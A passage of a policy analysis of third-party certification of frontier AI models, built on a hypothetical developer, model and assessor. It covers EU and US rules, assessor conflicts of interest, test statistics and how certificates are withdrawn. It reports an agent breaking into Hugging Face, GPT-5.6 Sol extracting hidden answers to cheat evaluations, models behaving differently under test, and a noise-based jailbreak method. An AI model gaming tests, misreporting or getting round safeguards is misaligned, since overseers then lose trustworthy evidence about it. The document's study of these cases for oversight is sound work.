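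The Commission can start such an evaluation in response to an alert from the scientific panel or without one. The panel has had 60 members since June, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and a third of them can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. If Larkfield refused access, the maximum fine would be 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On a turnover of $2 billion, 3% is $60 million, equal to sixty days of maximum fines under the FRONTIER Act.

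Article 82 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems even when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose a notified body has certified a system that recognises wanted people in railway stations, and the system meets every requirement in the Act. One station connects it to the ticket gates, which shut whenever the system finds a match, and passengers behind the gates get crushed. After evaluating the system, a national authority can accept that it complies and still require the company that sells it to remove the danger by a set date, in every copy it has sold in the EU. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

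The certificate can stay in force throughout, because the authority hasn't found any fault in it. This avoids a long argument about whether the Act's general requirements already covered the risk of passengers being crushed. But it is hard on the company, which must pay to change its product even though it complied with the law.

### Seven grounds

The last column of this table is a set of recommendations. No statute draws all of these lines.

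| Ground | Who is at fault | What it should justify on its own |
|---|---|---|
| False or withheld information | The developer, and the assessor if it knew | Reopening, or overriding if the truth would have changed the finding |
| Conflict of interest | The assessor | Reopening the affected work |
| Departure from the stated method, or limited access | The assessor for a departure; the developer for an unjustified refusal | Reopening, or setting the finding aside if the gap is central |
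| Material change to the model | Neither, unless the developer hid it | An assessment of the changed model |
| New evidence or an incident | Neither, unless one of them should have seen it coming | Reopening |
| Changed standard | Neither | An assessment under the new standard, after a transition |
| Plain disagreement on the merits | Neither | Questions |

Suppose that in March Larkfield's engineers watched Wren break into a copy of a power grid's control software, and Larkfield left this test out of the files it gave Ostrander. Ostrander may have done nothing wrong. The Office wouldn't discover the omission by reading Ostrander's supporting materials, so it would need a new assessment or an informant. In a similar European case, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's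 Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply.

If the power-grid test would have led Ostrander to the opposite conclusion, the Office should be able to set the finding aside without criticising Ostrander. Even a lie that didn't affect the finding is a reason to reopen it, because Ostrander will have taken Larkfield's word for other things. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer for a material misrepresentation in its post-assessment report to the Office. Section 5 has no equally explicit rule against lying to the assessor during the assessment, although hiding records might breach the duty to give access.

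Conflicts of interest are different because they establish a motive for bias but not that the results are wrong. The biologist who owned Larkfield shares may have run every test correctly. Courts have sometimes been strict about undisclosed conflicts anyway. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the Supreme Court set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator hadn't disclosed that one side had paid him about $12,000 in consulting fees over several years, though nobody accused him of actual bias. For Wren, the sensible remedy is to have another firm repeat the biology tests. The Office has no reason to redo the governance interviews, and it can't conclude from the biologist's shares that Wren is dangerous.

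The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can inspect American auditors' files without suspecting anything wrong. In about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, it found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The Board picks many audits because they look risky, so this figure overstates how common the problem is. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Similarly, if Ostrander had run only 140 of its 200 planned intrusions and estimated the rest, the Office would know that the finding lacked support. It could set the finding aside, but it couldn't declare that Larkfield's safeguards had failed. Who is to blame for the nine days depends on whether Larkfield had good security reasons for refusing thirty. If it did, neither company is at fault, but the evidence is still thin.

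The June certificate remains correct about Wren 3.2 after Larkfield changes Wren, so the Office only has to show that Larkfield is now selling something materially different. This is harder to show when the changes are small. Suppose each weekly update lets Wren complete one more of the 200 intrusions. No single update looks important, but after thirty weeks Wren completes 61 instead of 31. The Office should therefore compare the current model with the certified one rather than with the previous week's version.

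The August accident is the clearest reason to reopen, and section 5(h) specifically mentions critical safety incidents. Larkfield is mainly to blame because it had promised the monitoring. Ostrander shares some of the blame because it accepted that promise when it could have asked for proof. If a researcher's new testing method had exposed the danger instead, neither might be at fault. The Office's power to look behind the certificate is a separate matter from how strong the new evidence must be to overturn the finding.

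Suppose next that in January the Office starts to require developers to monitor every session in which an engineer runs an agent, instead of a sample, as the old rules allowed. Ostrander correctly applied the rules in force in June, so treating its finding as a mistake would be unfair. But if old findings were exempt forever, the new rule would not cover models already in use. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because the next report is never more than six months away. A four-year European certificate could still be valid after the standard it was based on has been replaced, so a new standard should set a date by which certified systems must meet it.

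An official may also read everything, find no fault and still think that 31 successful intrusions are too many. She should be able to ask Ostrander why it disagreed, but her opinion alone shouldn't override the finding.

The economist is pointing out an error, although her objection looks similar. Say Larkfield put Wren's benefits at $5 billion and its expected catastrophic harm at $3 billion, but reached the $5 billion by counting one estimate of $2.5 billion twice. The corrected benefits no longer outweigh the expected harm, so the finding fails the bill's test whatever anyone thinks of Ostrander's judgement. If the expected harm had been $1 billion, the benefits would still have outweighed it, and a corrected report would be enough.

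The Office should also make the final decision on what the law means. If one assessor counts profits to a developer's shareholders among a model's "anticipated benefits" and another doesn't, they are applying different standards, and their technical skill doesn't give them the authority to choose which standard applies.

### METR and the $400,000 of credits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI (2026) announced a "third-party assessment" by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and said the assessment would also inform its own technical report. METR did not certify anything, but its position was close enough to Ostrander's to test what counts as a conflict of interest.

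For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. METR took no payment, but TNW reported that the work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for its models. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture".

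METR says it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It also discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. METR's *Featured Research* page labels the OpenAI inquiry "Partnership" and the evaluations of DeepSeek's models "No company involvement". In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free model access as an example. METR still accepted some donations from laboratory employees at that time, so its rules have since become stricter.

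In LessWrong forum comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR's free tokens and access to future incidents depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another complained that the investigators couldn't query the model behind most of the activity. A third replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the planned two days proved too short. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

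The credits by themselves are a weaker incentive than a fee, because METR used them up on the inquiry and couldn't pay salaries with them. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would retain Ostrander and presumably pay it, so a rule strict enough to disqualify METR over credits would also disqualify most licensed assessors. The hope of being invited back is probably a stronger incentive, and METR would have had it even if it had paid for every token.

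Using OpenAI's model to read the evidence is a better reason to look again, and it is mainly a problem with the method. One commenter quoted a footnote about an analysis agent that did not make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed this and saw no sign of outright lying. A regulator would want to know how many similar accounts they missed.

A regulator could roughly check the report without much work. One person reading a message a minute would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages, but only about three days to read a random 2% sample. Reading the agents' private reasoning would take longer, though another company's model could help. If these checks broadly matched the report, it would matter little who had supplied the credits. The criticisms justify questions and perhaps such a check, but none shows that METR was wrong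 about what the agents did.

Public money would remove the dependence on OpenAI's credits, but there isn't much of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models that developers submit voluntarily, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. Thirty-seven such inquiries at $400,000 each would use up nearly all of that budget, leaving little for salaries.

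### How far should a regulator defer?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues that licensed assessors could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that politicians make. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* praised an earlier federal draft because it let an attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous model, rather than giving the government a "unilateral veto". On this view, the Office could check that Ostrander had done its work properly but would rarely substitute its own reading of the results.

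In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, calls that insulation fanciful. He points out that the evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't protected them from politics. He also expects assessors to meet the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and cost. His main example is the credit-rating agencies, which the government had also certified. Before the 2008 crash, they gave top ratings to packages of risky loans, and a bank that met resistance at one agency could go to another. The penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. If he is right about AI, a regulator that defers to Ostrander is in effect deferring to Larkfield's choice of assessor.

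Representative Gottheimer would give private findings even less weight. MeriTalk reported that he thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. On that view, Ostrander's report would at most be useful background to the NSA's own examination.

They disagree partly about values and partly about facts that somebody could check, such as whether assessors go easy on the clients who choose them. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution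 limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment supports Scholl's diagnosis, but the researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain the whole result. Scholl sees a drawback in random assignment, because it would remove the competition that is meant to drive better testing. The Gujarat experiment can't show how much that would matter, since auditors there already knew how to measure smoke. Fathom has also moved somewhat closer to Scholl's position. It now says that assessment should be compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, and that a competitive market suits voluntary assessment better than compulsory assessment.

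Gottheimer's claims are about current capacity and clearances, which more funding could change. Thousands of private contractors already hold clearances for defence work, so the government could clear Ostrander's staff too. It could also expand its own testing staff. Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year, more than six times its current budget, whether it reviews models itself or licenses others to do so.

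It's harder to tell whether a private finding would restrain officials. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the government acted without a systematic evaluation after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Freedman could say that a licensed assessor's finding would have made officials justify themselves. Scholl could answer that officials who act without an evaluation would also act against an assessor's finding.

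Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises a problem for all three. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). At Larkfield, for example, Ostrander identified the right weakness in June, but the agent still opened the valve in August.

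The Office could use section 5(h) to collect evidence on whether developers choose lenient assessors. Each year it could pick firms at random to repeat four of the sixteen or so reports, and compare their findings with those of the firms the developers chose. With only four pairs a year, it would quickly notice a large difference, but might need a decade to detect a small one.

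## What new evidence shows about a certified model

By September the Office knows two things about Wren that Ostrander didn't know in June. An agent has opened a valve at a chemical plant, and a university laboratory has drawn out a dangerous capability that Ostrander's tests missed. The certificate may be worthless, but neither event proves it. Ostrander certified that the risk was acceptable, not that Wren would never fail, and an acceptable risk sometimes leads to an accident. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain isn't proved wrong when it rains. To show that she was wrong, we would have to check many of her forecasts or find a mistake in how she made this one.

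### Four explanations for the same failure

Suppose Ostrander also sent Wren 300 requests for help with serious crimes, and Wren refused them all. Then, in September, Wren gives a customer working instructions for shutting down a hospital's network.

Ostrander's test may have been faulty, for example because another model answered some of the 300 requests meant for Wren. Testers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had this problem in June 2026, when a filter sent some of their requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. If Ostrander overlooked a similar switch in 60 requests, its finding about Wren lacked support from the day the partner signed it, even if Wren would have refused all 60.

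The test may also have been sound and the failure rare. If Wren gives harmful help once in every 1,000 such requests, it has a 74% chance of refusing 300 in a row. Customers who send 50,000 of these requests a year will still get about 50 harmful answers. A certificate that puts the failure rate below 1% is still correct after all of them. Someone who thinks 50 is too many disagrees with the standard rather than with Ostrander's work.

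Larkfield may have changed Wren or the tools around it without changing the name. Anthropic added a stricter hacking filter to Fable 5 before 1 July. On 7 August it loosened the biology safeguards, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An assessor who tested Fable 5 in early June, July and late August would have tested three different products under one name.

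Finally, attackers may have learned new techniques that Wren can't withstand, even if the model itself hasn't changed. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper by Ben Hayum, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method for getting prohibited answers out of models in February 2026.

Changes in the world can also make a model less dangerous. In a draft scale for rating such failures, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before any other tool could have helped attackers, but finding it today would not help them because every security scanner already detects it.

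If Larkfield has kept a working copy of Wren 3.2 with its June safeguards, the Office can narrow down these explanations by sending that copy the request that succeeded in September. If the copy keeps refusing, Larkfield has probably changed something that matters. If the copy answers, the Office should check Ostrander's logs for a fault in the test and ask whether the method of attack existed in June. An assessor should therefore require the developer to keep such a copy for as long as the certificate lasts.

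The valve accident needs less detective work, because Larkfield never started the monitoring it had promised.

### What 300 clean attempts can prove

If Wren fails on a share *p* of requests and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, so the model would pass Ostrander's test only about 4.9% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit, not the chance that Wren is safe enough.

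Dividing three by the number of attempts without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. To support a rate below one in a million, Ostrander would need about three million attempts without a failure, so ordinary testing can't establish that a very rare disaster is rare enough.

Attempts also have to be independent. If Ostrander wrote 30 requests in ten wordings each, Wren may have refused all ten versions of a request for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 attempts count as only 30, which support the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

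Now suppose that the university draws 50 fresh requests at random from the same categories, sends them to the same version of Wren, and gets three harmful answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of three or more failures would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50(0.01)(0.99⁴⁹) − 1,225(0.01²)(0.99⁴⁸) ≈ 1.4%.

This is strong evidence that the rate is above 1%. Chance is also a poor explanation for the difference between the two results. If the model had one constant failure rate, the three failures were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 350 attempts, and the chance that all three would fall among the university's 50 is (50 × 49 × 48)/(350 × 349 × 348), or about 0.3%. The Office should therefore look for a fault in one of the tests or a difference between them.

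The 1.4% figure assumes that the university decided in advance to make 50 attempts and would have published whatever it found. If twenty laboratories each made 50 attempts on a model with a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one saw three or more failures would be 24%. The public might hear only from that laboratory. The Office should therefore ask who else tested the model, and whether the university stopped as soon as it had three failures.

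All these calculations also assume that Wren behaves the same way with testers as with customers. If a model recognises tests, their results are weaker evidence, because it may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

### When the challenger searches for failures

Most challengers don't pick requests at random. They look for the ones that will work.

A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, so a random guess opens it 0.1% of the time. But a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries. If he opens the lock on the thirtieth, he has shown that 0.1% was the wrong figure to rely on if thieves can feel the clicks, though he hasn't disproved it as the success rate of a random guess.

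The method that the UK institute developed gets similar feedback from an AI model. Normally an attacker can't learn from a refusal how close the attempt came. As CNAS explains, the method adds random distortion to a batch of prohibited requests so that some get through, uses the share that gets through as a score, and improves the attack as it removes the distortion. Three successes among the last 50 attempts of such a search are almost no evidence of how often Wren fails in ordinary use, so nobody should include them in the 1.4% calculation.

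The same caution applies when a search finds nothing. In January 2026 Anthropic reported 198,000 attempts, over more than 1,700 hours, without a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many kinds of prohibited answer. The UK institute's stronger method appeared a month later. The usual statistical upper bound on the success rate, three divided by the number of attempts, would be one in 66,000, which means little here because the testers adapted their attacks instead of drawing them at random.

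A certificate meant to cover deliberate attacks should therefore state how much effort an attack takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how an assessor could work this out by turning the results of simulated attacks into curves that estimate the effort an attacker needs to get answers to a given number of dangerous requests. In clear cases, experts can compare the time an attacker would spend getting round the safeguards with the time the answers would save. In closer cases, a mathematical model converts the curves into an estimate of the yearly risk of harm.

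Ostrander might write that three experienced testers with ordinary customer accounts and $20,000 of computing needed 200 hours to get useful answers to 20 of 40 prohibited requests. If the university needs 900 hours to do the same, its result is consistent with the certificate, but if a student does it in an afternoon with a free account, the certificate has a serious problem. If Ostrander had written only that Wren was "resistant to misuse", Larkfield could dismiss the student's result and a critic could cite the university's as evidence against the certificate, and neither would clearly be wrong.

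What a faster result shows also depends on whether 200 hours is a minimum or a typical figure. If Ostrander says that no such team can succeed in less time, one team that does so proves it wrong. One fast team doesn't disprove a claim that half of such teams need longer, because that team may just have been lucky. But if that claim is true, the chance that five teams picked in advance by the Office would all be faster is only 1 in 32, or about 3%.

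Even if a first attack takes hours, others can copy it in minutes once the attacker publishes the technique. The certificate should therefore also include how quickly Larkfield expects to notice and block a known technique. First attacks can be fast too. CNAS reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute's testers are specialists, so an ordinary criminal would probably need longer.

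### One set of test runs, three results

Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

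Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it also worked out the results under two other scoring rules. The last column below is based on a hypothetical certificate stating that the model's time horizon is under 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Verdict on a 50-hour limit |
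|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under the limit |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Estimate over the limit, but the interval includes both outcomes |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over the limit |

Sol behaved the same way in all three rows. These runs could help an assessor support the certificate or a challenger attack it.

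Neither counting cheating as a success nor counting it as a failure is obviously right. Counting it as a success exaggerates a model's programming ability, because a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can write the software, and most real tasks have no hidden answer to copy. But finding and exploiting a weakness in the test is a kind of hacking, so an assessor who certifies a model's hacking risk shouldn't record it simply as a failed task. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

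METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A certificate based on the same judgement should cite that evidence, not the 11.3-hour figure.

Ostrander should choose its scoring rule before it sees any results and keep records of every run. If a critic later rescores the same runs and gets 270 hours, that raises a question about the method but isn't new evidence about the model. New runs in which the model finishes long tasks without cheating would be new evidence.

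### Fable 5 in June 2026

The most public dispute so far about a newly discovered failure did not involve a certificate. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block access to those abilities. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

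On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order didn't say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

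David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, described a similar trigger but gave a different account of Anthropic's response. He wrote that a trusted partner had reported a way around the barrier separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

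In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that assessing models was CAISI's job. According to these accounts, the Amazon report prompted the order, and the government says it also made its own assessment. Kessler's reported answers don't include a test result that an outsider could check.

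Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Sacks replied that a bypass serious enough to operate a cyberweapon was undeniably serious.

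These positions depend mostly on whether the bypass let people do anything they couldn't already do with other models. Anthropic later tested this and reported that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. That is the right kind of test, and on the published evidence Anthropic has the better argument about Amazon's examples. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the result doesn't show what else the technique might have unlocked. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If they were right, the examples in the report showed only some of what the bypass made possible.

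On 26 June the government sent a letter letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but it didn't exempt Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days and the public shutdown lasted 19, the figure De Mooy (2026) uses in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

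By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW described. Lutnick's word "now" suggests that officials thought the risk had changed, not that they had been wrong on 12 June. But the filter and the promises came at the same time, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter, the promises or a second look at the Amazon report persuaded the government.

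Fable 5 had no third-party certificate. The US government, the UK institute and private organisations had tested its safeguards before release, but none had signed a finding that the model met a stated standard, so the two sides argued about words such as "narrow" and "serious". If an assessor had certified that Fable 5 gave attackers no hacking ability beyond that of other public models, an independent party could have tested that claim by comparing the models on Amazon's examples and on new ones. A narrow bypass, however damaging, would not have contradicted a certificate that no universal jailbreak turned up in 1,000 hours.

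### What a reviewer should ask

When the university brings its discovery to the Office, the official handling it should first check whether it can be reproduced. She needs the exact requests, the settings and the number of attempts, including those that failed. A few repetitions may not be enough, because models don't give the same answer every time. If a technique works in 10% of attempts, ten repetitions will all fail about 35% of the time, and she would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Ostrander's results should also be reproducible. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic published for Fable 5, partly because those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing systems.

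She should also establish which version failed. "Wren 3.2" isn't precise enough if Larkfield updates the filters every week, so she needs the date, the build and the logs that show which model answered. The failure is direct evidence against the certificate only if it also occurs on the version Ostrander tested, or on one the certificate covers.

The safeguards in place during the test matter just as much. If the university used a copy of Wren without its usual refusals, it has shown that Wren is capable of the behavior, but not that a customer could get it to behave that way. That may still be important, because Larkfield's engineers or a thief might use such a copy. If the university got the same result through an ordinary customer account, it has shown that the public safeguards failed.

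Anthropic's draft scale rates the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. CNAS proposes similar criteria, and also considers whether the technique works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself.

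Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak a zero if it adds nothing to existing tools, which include other public models. This rightly excludes trivial discoveries, but it could also hide a danger that several models share. If three developers release models that can each disable a power grid, each developer can say its own model adds nothing to the other two. So the reviewer should also ask how much harm the model's answer could cause, even if other models would have given the same one.

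Last, she asks whether Larkfield can fix the problem, and what the fix would make worse. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 also blocked more harmless coding requests, and a fix that makes Wren refuse ordinary medical questions could hurt hospital patients. Some failures have no quick fix because the attacks use an ability that the model needs for legitimate work. If Larkfield does have a fix, the Office should ask another team to attack the repaired Wren with variations that Larkfield hasn't seen, because a filter built for one known trick will probably stop that trick, but the next attacker can change the trick.

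## How certificates are suspended and withdrawn

If the university's technique also works on the stored copy of Wren 3.2, Ostrander could narrow the scope of the certificate it signed in June to exclude some part of the model or some use of it. It could instead suspend the certificate until Larkfield fixes the problem, or withdraw it. After a withdrawal, Larkfield would need a new assessment before it could call Wren certified again.

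The hospital chain's triage software would keep running unchanged after any of these steps, because none of them switches Wren off. The chain would still have to work out what the change to the certificate means for its patients, insurers and contracts.

| Measure | Example | What the hospital chain should do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The certificate no longer covers agents that Larkfield's own engineers run | Check whether its own use is still covered (the triage software is) |
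| Suspension | The certificate has no effect from 10 September until Larkfield blocks the technique | Stop describing the software as certified, and put off new installations |
| Withdrawal | The certificate ends on 10 September | Decide whether to keep Wren, wait for a new certificate or change models |

Those who rely on a certificate also need to know why it was suspended or withdrawn. A company can lose a certificate because its product is dangerous or because it missed an audit, and a hospital that shuts down its triage software over a missed audit may harm patients needlessly. A useful notice gives the reason, the versions and uses affected, and the date from which the assessor no longer vouches for its finding.

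That date may be earlier than the date of the notice. If Wren had the hidden capability all along, the finding was wrong on 1 June, even though nobody knew it until September. If the danger came from the fine-tuning feature that Larkfield added in July, the finding was right for its first month. American auditors of company accounts make a similar distinction. They must act if they learn of facts that existed when they signed and would have changed their report, but they generally have no duty to keep watching for later events. Last year's accounts are fixed, but Wren can change every week, so an assessor of a frontier model needs both duties.

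Suspension is best suited to evidence that is serious but incomplete, since Ostrander can lift it if the university turns out to be mistaken. A suspension should have an end date, because an assessor could otherwise leave a certificate suspended indefinitely to avoid admitting a mistake.

### What the EU and ISO require

Under Article 44(3) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by an appropriate deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons for its decision, and an appeal procedure must be available.

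Suppose some of the railway stations replace their cameras, and the system that recognises wanted people begins to misidentify one passenger in 200 there instead of one in 20,000. The notified body could give the system's maker six weeks to correct it. If the maker missed the deadline, the body could restrict the certificate to stations with the old cameras. Withdrawing the whole certificate would be disproportionate if the system still worked well in those stations.

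During the six weeks, the certificate stays in force and the police keep stopping the wrong people. Article 44(3) doesn't set a maximum deadline. Article 20 partly makes up for this. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act, it must correct, disable or recall the system immediately and, where applicable, tell the organisations that use it.

The Act doesn't specify who may appeal. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have opened appeals to anyone with a legitimate interest in the decision, which might have included a passenger whom the police had wrongly stopped. The adopted text leaves out those words. It also doesn't specify whether a certificate stays suspended during an appeal. I think it should stay suspended, at least when it was suspended because of danger, because otherwise a provider could keep a bad certificate in force by appealing.

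ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, has more detailed rules. Its 2015 edition requires the certifier to suspend a certificate if, for example, the client has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, won't allow the regular audits or asks for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension. The certifier must restore the certificate if the client solves the problem, and must withdraw it or reduce its scope if the client doesn't do so in the time allowed. According to a note in the standard, most suspensions should last no more than six months. People who audited the client or made the original decision can't decide an appeal.

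These rules would apply to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Larkfield's AI management system. If Larkfield had promised in its risk plan to monitor its engineers' agents but never did, the certifier could treat that as a serious failure and suspend the certificate. Customers might not notice, because the standard doesn't require the certifier to announce a suspension, only to give a certificate's status to anyone who asks.

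Article 45 of the AI Act also doesn't require notified bodies to tell the public when they suspend or withdraw a certificate. A notified body must tell the national authority that supervises it, and the other notified bodies, about every certificate it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. Telling the other bodies is meant to prevent a provider from taking a rejected system to one of them without its knowing about the rejection. The Act's public database includes the number and expiry date of a system's certificate, and providers must keep their entries up to date, but the required information doesn't include whether the certificate is suspended.

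### The breast implant case

*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* arose from the Poly Implant Prothèse scandal. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received the company's breast implants in 2008. She had them removed in 2012, two years after the French authorities discovered that the company was using industrial silicone. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she sued its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. She argued that surprise visits, or checks of the company's delivery notes and invoices, would have exposed the fraud.

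The Court of Justice rejected a general duty to do these things, but it held that a notified body with evidence against a device must take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. One of those obligations was to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate when the manufacturer no longer met the requirements. Because the wording of that obligation is very close to Article 44(3) of the AI Act, a court would probably read the Act in the same way. A notified body that received the university's results in September therefore couldn't wait until the next yearly audit to act on them.

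The evidence only has to indicate that the product "may" not comply, so it can trigger a duty to investigate well before it would justify withdrawing the certificate. The court didn't specify how much evidence is enough, but a single emailed complaint from a customer probably isn't.

The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the product's end users, but left national law to decide when those users can claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court later in 2017 because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had received any warning. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the same company negligent in a case brought by other women.

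If an assessor has a duty to act only once it has evidence, it has a reason not to look for any. European law has since dealt with this problem for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a provider's quality management system, but has no provision for unannounced ones.

### Twenty-eight days under the FRONTIER Act

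Section 5(i) of the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives comes closer to a withdrawal procedure than anything else in American frontier-model legislation. The process starts when the assessor determines that an earlier favourable finding "is no longer valid". The dates below are the latest allowed if Ostrander makes that determination on 10 September.

| Day | Date | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
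| 0 | 10 September | Ostrander determines that its June finding is no longer valid |
| 7 | 17 September | Ostrander sends a supplemental report to the Office and Larkfield at the same time |
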